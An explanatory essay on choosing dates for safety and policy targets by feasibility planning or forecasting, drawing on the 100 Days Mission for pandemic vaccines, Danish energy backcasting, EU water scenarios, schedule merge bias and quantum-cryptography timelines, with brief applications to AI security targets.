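# Setting technology governance targets by feasibility planning or by forecasting

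## What a governance target is and two ways to choose its date

A governance target is a stated safety or policy outcome that someone commits to reach by a date or before a named event. Governments have long set such targets for energy, transport and public health. AI companies, governments and standards bodies now set them for artificial intelligence, for example when a company promises a certain level of computer security before it releases a more dangerous model. There are two main ways to choose a target's date. Planners can list the steps that the outcome needs and work out how soon people could finish them, or they can predict when the danger will arrive, or when the safeguard will exist, and set the date to match. The two methods can give dates years apart.

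The 100 Days Mission, an international goal for pandemic medicine, is a useful first case because nobody can say when the next pandemic will start. The goal came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of public, private and charitable bodies that funds vaccine development. On 10 March 2021, CEPI (2021) announced a "moonshot" to help cut the development of a vaccine against a new threat to 100 days, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. The pandemic preparedness partnership, a group of experts advising the British presidency of the G7 (seven large industrial democracies), then widened the goal. Its *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), dated 12 June, proposed that rapid tests, a first set of treatments and vaccines ready for mass production should all exist within 100 days of an international emergency.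 The G7 leaders took up the idea in their communiqué the next day, promising to support science in shortening the development cycle "from 300 to 100 days" (G7, 2021).

So the organisers set a duration, counted from the start of the emergency, instead of a calendar date. The preparations did have a calendar date. The partnership admitted that there was no clear deadline for being ready, took this as a reason to hurry, and proposed to be ready within five years, so its roadmap ended in June 2026.

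### The parts of a target

A target needs an outcome, a criterion for having reached it, a date or event, and somebody who is responsible. The outcome here is the availability of tests, treatments and vaccines. The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, bases its criteria mostly on regulators' decisions. Rapid tests must have approval for immediate use. Treatments and vaccines must have emergency use authorisation, the provisional permission that a regulator can grant in a crisis, and vaccine makers must be prepared to produce at scale. These criteria are good because anyone can check whether a regulator has given permission, but they are narrow because they could be met before any vaccine doses were delivered.

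The choice of starting event matters for a 100-day target. The partnership counted from the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, and on that count the first COVID-19 vaccine took 307 days, from 30 January to 2 December 2020. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* gives 326 days because CEPI counted from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI's 2021 announcement gave 314 days, counted from the release of the sequence to the day Pfizer and BioNTech submitted their trial data for review. The 19-day difference between the first two counts matters little in a span of 307 days, but it is almost a fifth of 100 days. Counting from an official declaration can also hide a delay in making it. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, recall that 138 days passed between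 the first reports to the WHO and the declaration in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. A vaccine on day 100 of that emergency would have come almost eight months after the first reports.

The WHO's declaration works as a trigger, which means a duty takes effect when an observable event happens rather than on a calendar date. Under the partnership's plan, the declaration would switch regulators to faster approvals and release money for purchases. Triggers suit dangers whose timing nobody knows, as long as someone is watching for the event and has the authority to announce it.

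Responsibility is the weakest part of the Mission. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission*, the first report contained 25 recommendations, and the partnership proposed an owner for them. For example, it asked CEPI to coordinate work on prototype vaccines and publish its progress every year. But the partnership only "encouraged" governments and companies to act, and it left the lead organisations to work out the costs later. Nobody in particular is responsible if a vaccine isn't ready within 100 days. A technology-forcing rule, by contrast, normally names the firms that must comply. Such a rule is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when lawmakers adopt it.

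### "What would it take?" and "What will happen?"

A feasibility study is an inquiry into whether people can reach a goal, by what steps, at what cost and how soon. Its question is "what would it take?", and CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) has almost exactly that for a title. CEPI named five areas of preparation:

- a library of prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic
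- networks of clinical trials with their procedures agreed in advance
- faster ways to detect that a vaccine has produced an immune response
- factories near likely outbreaks, with capacity reserved before any emergency
- better surveillance, so that the alarm sounds earlier

CEPI set its 100-day target more than a year and a half before it published this list. Setting the target first is typical of backcasting, a method from energy research in which planners start from a desired future state and work backwards to the steps that would connect it to the present. CEPI justified the target by how fast an epidemic spreads. When a COVID-19 vaccine became available in December 2020, there had been almost 70 million cases worldwide, whereas a vaccine in April would have arrived after a little over 2 million.

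A forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, or of when it will probably occur, regardless of what anyone wants to happen. A conditional forecast, which applies only if someone takes a named action or a named event occurs, falls between forecasting and feasibility planning. Modellers at Imperial College London used the same if-then reasoning about the past when they estimated, for CEPI, that COVID-19 vaccines available within 100 days of the virus being sequenced could have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. That estimate depends on their model and on the assumption that vaccines were ready that early, and it doesn't indicate whether the world will manage 100 days next time.

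The most common mistake is to read a feasibility study as a forecast. A feasibility study estimates the earliest possible readiness date under stated assumptions, which nearly always include people doing what the plan requires. The partnership wrote that its recommendations would need sustained funding before a pandemic. A forecaster using the same roadmap in 2021 would have had to estimate how likely that funding was, and the partnership had noted that funding historically falls once a health threat has faded.

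A plan can be unlikely to finish on time even when each of its steps is likely to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of CEPI's five areas independently had an 80 percent chance of being ready by June 2026. The chance that all five would be ready is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A planner could truthfully call that date feasible even though a forecaster would expect it to be missed. In practice the steps were not independent, since a few donors paid for much of the work. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that in the 2024 financial year the US government was the largest funder of research on all but three of the diseases the Secretariat tracks, so one change in US policy could slow many steps at once.

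Something like this happened. Research funding fell that year by 18 percent for COVID-19 and by 29 percent for the other priority diseases, excluding two that the Secretariat had just added to its list. Funding for technologies that can be used against many diseases rose by 21 percent. But in August 2025 the US agency for biomedical emergencies cancelled 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines, with a listed value of $500 million. Only three vaccine candidates had moved up a trial phase since the Secretariat's previous scorecard. In January 2026, five months before the end of the roadmap, the Secretariat judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas".

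One of the plan's main assumptions failed, so the plan was never tested, and the outcome does not show that the planners misjudged the science. CEPI (2026) still maintains that the science for much faster vaccines exists and that keeping it ready takes steady investment. That may well be true, but it is a claim about feasibility. A government that wants to know whether it will have a vaccine by a given year also needs to estimate how much will be invested.

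### Forecasting the danger and forecasting the response

"Forecast" can refer to two different predictions, and mixing them up causes much confusion. One is the arrival date, when the danger or capability that the measure is meant to address appears. The other is the date when the measure will be ready. A person can know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other, because they depend on different evidence. For pandemics, the evidence about arrival comes from animal viruses and the history of outbreaks, while the evidence about readiness comes from budgets, trial networks and the habits of regulators.

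Although the partnership planned by feasibility and declined to forecast when the next pandemic would arrive, it still had to predict which kinds of virus might cause one, because nobody can prepare vaccines against every virus. Scientists know of 25 virus families that infect humans. Since past pandemics had mostly come from respiratory viruses, the partnership put coronaviruses and influenza first, followed by a second group that included Ebola.

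In May 2026, about a month before the preparations were due to end, the WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The response was fast by the standards of earlier epidemics. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, report that the declaration came 12 days after the first reports to the WHO, that CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and that the first volunteers received trial doses 80 days after the first reported case. Those were early safety trials, however. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that the outbreak was still spreading to new districts at the end of August. On 16 September, about three weeks after day 100, CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reported more than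 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, with no licensed vaccine yet available.

This is a single case, and the partnership had prepared for others first. It had warned in 2021 that some pathogens would need many years of work, so we can learn little from the outbreak about how the world would now handle a new coronavirus. But the case does show that a target set without an arrival forecast leaves open whether the work will be finished in time. The five years were a judgement about how fast people ought to move and were not tied to the date the vaccine would be needed.

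The two predictions also affect one another. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat describes research funding as reactive, with money following outbreaks. It counted $50 million in 2024 for H5N1 bird flu, which had already infected American poultry and dairy cattle, and compared this with the low spending on earlier coronaviruses before COVID-19. If governments fund safeguards only once they are frightened, a credible forecast that a danger is near may lead them to act sooner, and a reassuring forecast may delay them. Anyone predicting when a safeguard will be ready therefore has to consider when people will expect the danger to arrive.

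### Estimating how long the work will take

Lead time is the time from the decision to start a measure until it works. The 100 Days Mission sets a target for one lead time, but it depends on a much longer one, the five years of preparation that were supposed to make the 100 days possible. Planners can compare a lead time with the uncertain arrival date of a danger to calculate when to start, and they may find that work must begin well before anyone is sure of the danger.

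The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it determines the earliest possible finish. In 2020 the American company Moderna had a vaccine ready for its first human trial 25 days after the WHO's declaration. The first approval by a major regulator came on day 307, for the rival vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Faster design in the laboratory could have saved at most a few weeks, since most of the time went on later steps. Money alone cannot shorten some of those steps. Researchers traditionally wait 14 to 21 days to observe a full immune response, which is a large share of a 100-day path, so CEPI wanted research into earlier signs of one.

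An inside view is an estimate built from the details and plan of the case at hand. For a 100-day vaccine, the planner would add up the days for design, trials, review and manufacture along the critical path. An outside view is an estimate built from how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The pandemic preparedness partnership noted that new vaccines often take up to 15 years to develop, so 100 days looks absurd if the reference class is all new vaccines. If the class includes only vaccines developed in a global emergency, with earlier work on related viruses to build on, the best time is 307 days, but the class has very few members. The outside view guards against planners' optimism, but the choice of reference class can determine the estimate, and a technology with no close precedent may have no good class.

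Both difficulties are worse in AI, which has few past safeguards to count. Unlike in a pandemic, no body with the WHO's standing declares that a dangerous capability has arrived, and the developer of a model mostly judges that for itself. The companies that would have to build many of the safeguards are also building the systems that make them necessary, so they partly control when the danger arrives, as vaccine makers do not with a virus.

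Several kinds of evidence bear on which method gives better dates. The oldest is conceptual argument about whether working backwards from a goal makes sense at all. Calculation can show when a delay becomes dangerous, and controlled experiments have tested how people estimate their own finishing times. Long records exist of technology forecasts, which can be compared with events, and of plans and roadmaps that were carried out or abandoned. Laws that required technology before it was available provide cases where missing a date had legal consequences. Evidence from AI is recent and limited, and consists mainly of security plans, company deadlines and capability triggers.

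## The case for working backwards from a goal, and the replies

Backcasting began in the 1970s as an alternative to energy forecasting. Planners then usually predicted how much fuel and electricity people would want and planned supply to match. In *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976), the American physicist Amory Lovins described two paths for the United States. The "hard" path led to ever more large power stations, and the "soft" path to efficient use of energy and a growing share of renewable sources. Lovins treated the two paths as a choice the country could make, whatever the existing trends.

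The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed that analysts set policy goals first and then work out how to meet them. His *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990) extended it to environment and development problems over the next 20 to 100 years. *Essence of backcasting* (1996), by the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg, added much of the theory. The method is now common in sustainability research. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) found 753 papers on it from 1973 to 2022, though that count doesn't measure how often anyone reached the goals.

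### Robinson's procedure, with an energy example

Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, list six steps in Robinson's procedure. They applied the steps, in a slightly different order, to Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. Their figures are in petajoules (PJ), each about 278 gigawatt-hours.

1. **Determine the objectives.** The aim in Zealand was to cut greenhouse gas emissions in line with the recommendations of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.
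2. **Specify goals, constraints and targets.** By 2050 all of the region's energy would come from renewable sources within the region. Damsø and colleagues ruled out imported biomass because growing it can change how people use land elsewhere, and they kept food production at its current level.
3. **Describe the present system.** In 2008 the region used 96 PJ, with oil as the largest source. It emitted the equivalent of 9.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 80 percent of it from energy.
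4. **Specify exogenous variables**, meaning the conditions that the plan takes as given. The main one here was growth in demand for heating, transport and other uses of energy, which would raise consumption to 187 PJ by 2050 if nobody acted.
5. **Undertake scenario analysis.** Damsø and colleagues estimated that efficiency and savings could reduce the 187 PJ to 75 PJ, and that the region could produce 129 PJ of renewable energy. They then matched sources to uses. They placed wind power first, then manure and household waste, and finally the sources that planners can use flexibly, such as energy crops.
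6. **Undertake impact analysis.** Planners work out the social, economic and environmental consequences of the scenario and compare them with the goals from step 2. If they conflict, the planners go back and revise.

The scenario work produces the pathway from the 2050 system back to the first measures. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, point out that some backcasting studies reason back from the future, while others start from the present with the end point in mind.

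The Zealand figures show what a backcast can establish. Unchecked demand would exceed the renewable supply by 58 PJ, so the region cannot meet the goal without savings. The potential savings are 112 PJ. If people achieved only half of them, demand would be 131 PJ, still more than the 129 PJ available, and some of that supply would be lost in conversion. So the region needs well over half of the possible savings. This is a useful result that follows from arithmetic and engineering estimates, but it is not a forecast that people in Zealand will save that much.

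### Why not simply plan from a forecast?

Dreborg recommended backcasting when the dominant trends are part of the problem. In Zealand the trend is a near doubling of energy use. A planner who treated the projected 187 PJ for 2050 as fixed would plan to supply that much, and the region would then have to import energy. Wilson and colleagues similarly write that forecasts of the most likely future do not usually capture the sharp breaks with current trends that sustainability goals require.

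This is a good argument against extending a line on a graph and treating the result as unavoidable, but a weaker one against forecasting in general, because a forecaster can predict that a trend will change. The Zealand planners' backcast itself contains a forecast of demand, and without it they could not have known how large the savings had to be.

A related argument is that forecasts depend on decisions nobody has taken yet. Energy use in 2050, for example, depends on building standards, fuel taxes and investment in railways. A forecaster who gives a single figure has to assume something about all of these, so a government that uses the figure to choose its policies is reasoning in a circle. Conditional forecasts, which give one figure for each policy, avoid most of this problem. The 187 PJ and 75 PJ in the Danish study are close to being a pair of conditional forecasts.

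But part of the argument still holds. A government deciding whether to pay for home insulation needs to know what the insulation would achieve, and has little use for a forecast of its own decision. A town whose energy plan depends on that insulation does need to forecast the decision, because the town doesn't control it. This suggests that people can plan the steps they control but have to forecast the rest.

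The last argument is that publishing a forecast can change what happens. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it brings about the outcome, as when a prediction that a bank will fail causes the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. It is self-defeating if publishing it prevents the outcome, as when a warning of a water shortage leads people to use less water. In either case, we cannot judge the forecaster's skill just by comparing the forecast with the result.

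A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose, as an invented rule, that whenever someone publishes a demand forecast above Zealand's 129 PJ of renewable supply, officials pay for savings equal to half of the predicted excess. If *F* is the published forecast and *D* is the demand that follows, then

*D* = 187 − ½(*F* − 129).

If a forecaster publishes 187 PJ, officials who believe the forecast respond with 29 PJ of savings, so demand is 158 PJ and the forecast is wrong. A forecaster who understands the officials' rule can instead publish about 168 PJ, the only value at which *F* and *D* are equal. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that an accurate public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast.

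So a published forecast can still be accurate, but the forecaster has to predict people's reaction to it as well as the trend. The example also shows why someone with a goal needs more than an accurate forecast. The forecast of 168 PJ correctly predicts that the region will miss its target of 129 PJ by 39 PJ, but somebody still has to ask what would bring demand down to the target. Targets change behaviour too, which is usually why people publish them, so the effect of publicity is no general reason to prefer backcasts to forecasts. It does mean that a forecaster who warns of a danger should say what response the forecast already assumes.

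### Finding options and proving claims

Dreborg's most important claim for anyone setting a date is that backcasting belongs to the context of discovery, not the context of justification. In the philosophy of science, discovery is how people come up with an idea, and justification is how they show that it is true. A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will want experiments before they accept it. On Dreborg's view, a backcast helps people find options they had overlooked because they were thinking about current trends, but other evidence has to show whether those options would work.

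Robinson asked somewhat more of working backwards. In his definition, which Dreborg quotes and the consultancy The Cynefin Co (2012) reproduced in a blog post, its purpose includes determining "the physical feasibility of that future". The two positions are compatible if we separate the claims that a backcast might support. If the resource estimates are right, the Danish study gives grounds for two claims about quantities, that Zealand cannot supply itself without large savings and that it physically could with them.

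Claims about dates are different, because a backcast usually starts with the date already chosen. Damsø and colleagues chose 2050 and then designed a system for that year. In *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, a European freshwater study by Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), the participants moved the horizon from 2025 to 2050, mostly to include the effects of climate change, which was a sensible reason but unrelated to how long the work would take.

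A backcast assumes its end date, so citing it as proof that the date is realistic is circular. If an AI company picks 2028 for a security measure and works backwards, the milestones will fit 2028 because the company arranged them to fit. To support the date, the company would need to estimate how long each step takes without looking at the deadline, and have some reason to think that the people responsible will start on time. If the steps along the critical path would take until 2030, the backcast is useful because it shows that the 2028 date cannot work.

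### What forecasters can reply

The Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson accepted much of the criticism of forecasting, but in *Historical determinism and backcasting in futures studies* (2000) they argued that people need forecasts to know when to use backcasting. If existing trends and policies will reach the goal anyway, there is no reason to redesign a whole energy system. Höjer later built this check into his procedure. As Kishita and colleagues describe it, the analysts set a goal and then ask whether society could reach it without structural change. If it could, ordinary planning is the better method. The analysts imagine a different system only if it could not.

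This reply seems right, and the Zealand study illustrates it, since the gap between 187 PJ and 129 PJ made a backcast worth doing. But it means that errors in the forecast carry over. A demand forecast that is much too high can lead a government to rebuild a system that needed only modest changes, while one that is too low can lead it to carry on as before until there is no time left to change the system.

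The reply also applies to AI, where most targets have much shorter horizons than those backcasting was made for. Robinson had 20 to 100 years in mind. In a comparison of methods, Wilson and colleagues matched backcasting to horizons of more than 30 years and decision analysis, a set of techniques for choosing between defined options, to horizons of less than five. AI fits some of the other conditions that favour backcasting, since current trends in AI are part of the problem and many of the burdens fall on people outside the companies that make the decisions. But a company that wants a known security measure within two years has little time for structural change and will usually do better with an ordinary project plan. Backcasting better suits an outcome that needs new institutions, such as a system of international inspections, though even there AI planners may not have the decades that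 energy planners assumed.

Another objection is that anyone can choose a desirable end state without considering how likely it is. Kishita and colleagues reproduce a scheme by the futures researcher Roy Amara that sorts futures into three partly overlapping categories: probable, possible and preferable. Some preferable futures are neither probable nor possible, and a group that begins by describing the future it wants can easily choose one of these.

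Defenders of backcasting deliberately ignore likelihood at the start. A future may be unlikely only because nobody has tried to bring it about, and a group that discards every unlikely option will never find out which ones it could have made likely. This is a fair defence of the first stage, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to depend on the result. A safeguard with a 10 percent chance of being ready in time may be worth pursuing, but a government that relies on it may neglect a less attractive safeguard with an 80 percent chance. Someone therefore has to estimate likelihood before the government commits.

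The most serious practical objection is that a group can write down a complete pathway in which half of the steps depend on organisations that never agreed to take them. Damsø and colleagues acknowledged that the Region of Zealand has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. Even if all the figures were correct, the plan could fail because a utility preferred to keep its coal plant.

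Backcasting studies often have little to offer at this point. Wilson and colleagues observe that researchers have written much more about the method's merits and early steps than about how to choose policies at the end. In their comparison of methods, uncertainties are the reason for using backcasting, yet the method leaves them "not addressed". For a study of the region around Vancouver, they designed a remedy that treats the last step as a decision problem. Policy-makers state what they value, devise options that serve those values, and compare how well each option does. This shows participants the trade-offs, but it cannot make a reluctant outsider cooperate.

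People can also easily mistake agreement on a distant goal for willingness to act. The Cynefin Co says that groups reach consensus more easily about the long term than about the near future, especially when changing policy would be politically damaging. Most ministers who endorse a goal for 2050 will be out of office by then, so a vote on next year's budget is better evidence of what they will do.

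### Working backwards in several different futures

Repeating a backcast under different conditions can make it less dependent on a single hopeful story. Exploratory scenarios are accounts of what could happen, not predictions or goals. Kok and colleagues combined them with backcasting in an EU-funded project on the future of Europe's fresh water. About 15 people from business, government, science and campaign groups attended each workshop, along with a similar number of the project's own experts.

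At the earlier workshops, participants wrote four stories about Europe up to 2050. In one, global markets dominated. In another, Europe closed its borders and tried to supply itself. The third relied on EU policy and eventually on partnerships between government and business, and the fourth described a slow turn towards local sustainability. At the last workshop, in Paris in January 2010, four groups each took one story as a fixed background and had to find a route to "sustainable management, supply and use of water" by 2050. They had to list the obstacles and opportunities in their story, the milestones, and the actions needed to reach them.

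The groups produced 243 such items. Kok and colleagues then looked for "robust" elements, meaning ones that could work in all four futures, and found 15, more than they had expected. They used three methods to identify them, and only one element, raising public awareness, came out of all three. The list also included lack of money and weak government, which are obstacles every plan would face rather than actions.

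All four plans included awareness campaigns, but the groups scheduled them anywhere between 2010 and 2030 and assigned them to different organisations. Kok and colleagues concluded that none of the elements seemed fully robust, because the timing, the responsible body or the source of money changed from one future to another. The exercise therefore produced some agreement about what to do but very little about when to do it. None of the four plans appeared to have enough money to reach its end point.

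The goal changed as well. Each group kept the shared wording but put something else first. In the market-led future, for example, the participants wanted sustainable water supply only as far as economic interests allowed. This is probably realistic, since governments do trade one goal against another, but it means the four plans were no longer for quite the same outcome.

The two halves of the project also produced different results for the Water Framework Directive, the main EU law protecting fresh water. In two of the earlier stories, the law succeeded in part of Europe. When the groups worked backwards, it failed in all four futures, at least at first, and every group thought the law's timetable was too optimistic. Listing obstacles may have made people more cautious. But only five stakeholders attended all three scenario workshops, so the difference may also reflect a change in who attended.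 Showing whether planning backwards alters people's estimates requires controlled experiments.

Of the 13 stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire after the last workshop, 85 percent were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios, but only 54 percent with the robust strategies. Such a small survey, taken on the day, cannot show whether the strategies would work. It is more revealing that the groups were very specific about when things should happen and for how long, but much vaguer about who should do them and how. A date is the easiest part of a milestone to write down, but it commits nobody until someone is responsible for the milestone. Kok and colleagues attribute the vagueness partly to a lack of time.

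### What "feasible" can mean

Much of the disagreement about backcasting comes from people using the word "feasible" in at least three senses. A goal is physically feasible if it breaks no law of nature and the materials and technology could exist in time. It is economically feasible if someone can pay for it without giving up things that matter more to them. It is politically feasible if the people and organisations it depends on could be brought to cooperate. The Zealand plan is physically feasible on its own assumptions, but the energy figures alone cannot establish whether it is economically or politically feasible.

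Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp, who study energy and climate policy, define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions" in *The feasibility of climate action* (2023). This definition covers all three. Under it, a plan that assumes steady funding for 20 years is feasible only if steady funding is reasonable to expect, and judging that takes evidence about how governments have behaved. A feasibility study therefore needs some forecasting, but it does not forecast the outcome, because a realistic assumption need not be the most likely one.

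In an earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp proposed three questions to ask when someone says a goal is feasible.

"Feasibility of what?" calls for identifying the particular actions behind the goal. In Zealand, these include achieving well over half of the potential energy savings, which is harder to picture and to promise than "100 percent renewable energy".

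The question "When and where?" matters because the same action has different costs in different places and decades. Zealand's borders are administrative, and its electricity network connects to the neighbouring Copenhagen region's. A plan for both regions could rely on exchanging electricity between them, which self-sufficiency rules out.

"For whom?" is about who has the money and authority to act. The plan could be feasible for the Danish state, which could change taxes and building rules to bring about the savings, but infeasible for the Region of Zealand, which can mostly only ask for them.

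These questions apply to AI with little change. Suppose engineers could protect a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service within two years. A company with a very large budget might manage that, but a small developer might not be able to afford it. Even the large company might refuse if the protections slowed its research while its competitors went without them. The realistic date would then depend on a law or an agreement between companies. Two people could therefore agree about all of the engineering, yet one could truthfully call the measure feasible in two years while the other truthfully called it infeasible before 2035.

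## How lead times and arrival dates combine

Suppose those two people came to agree that the company could finish the protections in three years. They would still need a forecast of when a foreign intelligence service will be able to steal the model to know whether three years was soon enough. Someone with only the forecast couldn't tell whether work must begin now or could wait.

A short rule combines the two. If work starts at time *s* and takes *L* years, the measure is ready at *s* + *L*. If *T* is the arrival date of the danger, then

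chance of being ready first = P(*T* > *s* + *L*),

which is the chance that the danger arrives after the work is finished. A feasibility study estimates *L*, a forecast gives the probabilities for *T*, and the planner chooses *s*. The rule doesn't say how high the chance ought to be. Somebody still has to decide how much risk of being late is acceptable.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Forecasters think there is a 5 percent chance that a danger will arrive by the end of the first year, 12 percent by the end of the second, 20 percent by the third, 35 percent by the fourth and 45 percent by the fifth. A safeguard against it takes three years to build. A government that starts now will finish at the end of the third year, so it has an 80 percent chance of finishing before the danger arrives.

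| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance of being ready first | Chance if the whole forecast moves two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | End of year 3 | 80% | 95% |
| In one year | End of year 4 | 65% | 88% |
| In two years | End of year 5 | 55% | 80% |

Under the original forecast, waiting one year lowers the chance that the safeguard will be ready in time by 15 percentage points. If the danger would do $10 billion of damage and the safeguard would prevent all of it, starting now instead of next year is worth up to $1.5 billion. If the safeguard would prevent only 60 percent of the damage, that figure falls to $0.9 billion. The government can compare this with the extra cost of starting now, such as overtime or equipment bought before the design is final.

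If extra spending cut the lead time from three years to two, a government starting now would have an 88 percent chance of being ready before the danger arrives, up from 80 percent. That gain is worth up to $0.8 billion. This is less than the loss from a one-year delay, because the danger is more likely to arrive in year 4 than in year 3.

Now suppose the whole forecast moves two years later. The feasibility study still puts the earliest finish at the end of year 3, but a one-year delay now loses only 7 points, worth $0.7 billion, which is about half as much as before. A planner who knew only the lead time would have spent the same amount on finishing sooner in both cases.

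Lead times are uncertain as well. If the work is equally likely to take two years or four, the average is still three, but the chance of being ready first is the average of 88 and 65 percent, or 76.5 percent. That is slightly worse than the 80 percent for a certain three years, because finishing a year late loses 15 points and finishing a year early gains only 8. Uncertainty can also improve the odds. For a government that waits a year to start, the same spread gives the average of 80 and 55 percent, or 67.5 percent, against 65 percent for a certain three years. Planners therefore need the range of lead times as well as the average to work out the odds.

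This averaging assumes that the lead time and the arrival date are independent. They may not be, since funding often rises when people are alarmed, as it does in pandemic research. The work would then tend to go fastest when time was short, so the odds would be better than calculated. The odds would be worse than calculated if the danger disrupted the work as it approached.

### How a list of steps gives the wrong lead time

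Planners usually work out a lead time by listing steps, but a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to, as in the earlier example with invented odds for CEPI's five areas of preparation. If a plan has five necessary and independent steps, each 85 percent likely to be on time, the chance that all five are on time is 44 percent. If people do the steps one after another, the chance of meeting the final date may be somewhat higher, because a step that finishes early can make up for one that runs late.

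When steps run in parallel, the last one to finish sets the date, so one team finishing early does not make up for another finishing late. If three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of finishing by month 24, the chance that all three do is 12.5 percent. Each team would need a chance of about 79 percent for the whole project to have a 50 percent chance.

This matters for the readiness rule because each team would truthfully give two years as its even-odds estimate of the project's lead time. A planner who used that figure in the example above would expect an 88 percent chance of being ready first. But if the project takes four years whenever it misses month 24, the real chance is about 68 percent.

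Schedule analysts call the extra risk of delay where parallel paths meet "merge bias". *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates it with the tests at the end of a building project. If two tests each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 percent. A third test with the same chance lowers this to 22 percent.

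The same guidance describes the schedule for the third of the US Coast Guard's National Security Cutters, a class of large patrol ship. In February 2011 the schedule had 3,920 activities left. The milestone that most worried the shipbuilder, Northrop Grumman, depended on 57 earlier activities and was already five days behind. A programme review two months before had identified only one risk, and nobody had run a schedule risk analysis because the contract didn't require one. Even if each of the 57 activities had independently had a 99 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance of them all doing so would have been about 56 percent. GAO doesn't give the real odds, so the case shows that the schedule was vulnerable to delay but not how late the ship would be.

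Steps often share a source of money, as CEPI's did. Suppose that the five steps with an 85 percent chance each all rely on one budget, which has an 80 percent chance of approval. With the money, each step has a 95 percent chance of being on time, and without it, 45 percent. Each step still has an 85 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time rises from 44 to 62 percent, because the steps now tend to be on time or late together. For the same reason, the chance that at least three are late rises from under 3 percent to about 12 percent.

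Correlation therefore makes both a smooth project and a very late one more likely. GAO found the greater risk of lateness in a simulated schedule for building a house. When the analysts assumed a strong correlation between the times taken by related trades, the date with an even chance of being met moved only from 25 to 24 February, but the date with an 80 percent chance moved from 4 to 9 March. A planner who wants to be fairly sure of finishing by a given date needs to know about shared causes, even though they can have little effect on the middle estimate.

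Finding the shared cause also shows people where to act. In the invented plan, securing the budget would raise the chance that every step is on time from 62 to 77 percent, more than improving any single step could.

### Why the median arrival date is a poor deadline

The median arrival date is the date by which the danger has a 50 percent chance of having arrived, so a safeguard finished on that date has a 50 percent chance of being late. Governments can easily turn this forecast into a deadline. In the worked example, the median is later than year 5. A government that treated it as the deadline would conclude that it had at least two years to spare, but waiting those two years would reduce its chance of being ready before the danger arrives from 80 to 55 percent.

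The most likely single year, called the mode, can be even less informative. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites an AI forecast in which the most likely year was 2028, although the forecaster gave only a 27 percent chance of the event happening by then. Ord also points out that most people hear a named year as a precise prediction. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss the warning altogether, even though the forecaster had allowed for that outcome.

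A better deadline is based on the acceptable risk of being late. A government that will accept a 20 percent risk should finish by the date at which the forecast reaches 20 percent, which in the example is the end of year 3. If it will accept only 5 percent, it should finish by the end of year 1, which is impossible because the work takes three years. It can then look for a quicker safeguard, try to delay the danger, or admit that it is accepting more risk than it wanted.

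Large quantum computers, for example, could break the public-key cryptography that protects online communication, and nobody knows when one will be built. *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) argues against planning around the most likely date. Even if such a machine would probably never exist in our lifetimes, the people who maintain security software would still have to prepare, because their users want much better than even odds of being safe. Cryptographers normally work with tiny risks. Valsorda recalls a reviewer objecting, rightly in his view, because of an attack with about a 1 in 537 million chance of success.

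Valsorda moved his own finishing date from 2035 to 2029 after two new papers sharply lowered the estimated size of the machine needed. He admits he doesn't understand all the physics and is relying on experts who say the danger may be close. That is reasonable for someone whose job is to limit risk, but it means the soundness of his deadline depends on those experts' judgement.

The earlier deadline changed what Valsorda wanted engineers to build, as well as how fast. When the deadline was 2035, he wanted them to take the time to redesign internet protocols for the new digital signatures, which are much larger than the old ones. For 2029, he wants them to put the large signatures into systems designed for small ones. He would also give up most "hybrid" signatures, which combine an old method with a new one in case somebody breaks the new one. A feasibility study for 2035 would therefore have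 described a different and probably better system, so its lead time would not have applied to the 2029 plan.

### When starting early is worth more, and when it is worth less

Some safeguards must be in place well before the danger arrives. An attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them years later with a quantum computer. Mosca (2015) therefore argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems protecting long-term secrets have to switch to quantum-resistant encryption sooner than others. Under his rule, some secrets will be exposed if the time they must stay secret plus the time the switch will take is longer than the time until a quantum computer can break the current encryption.

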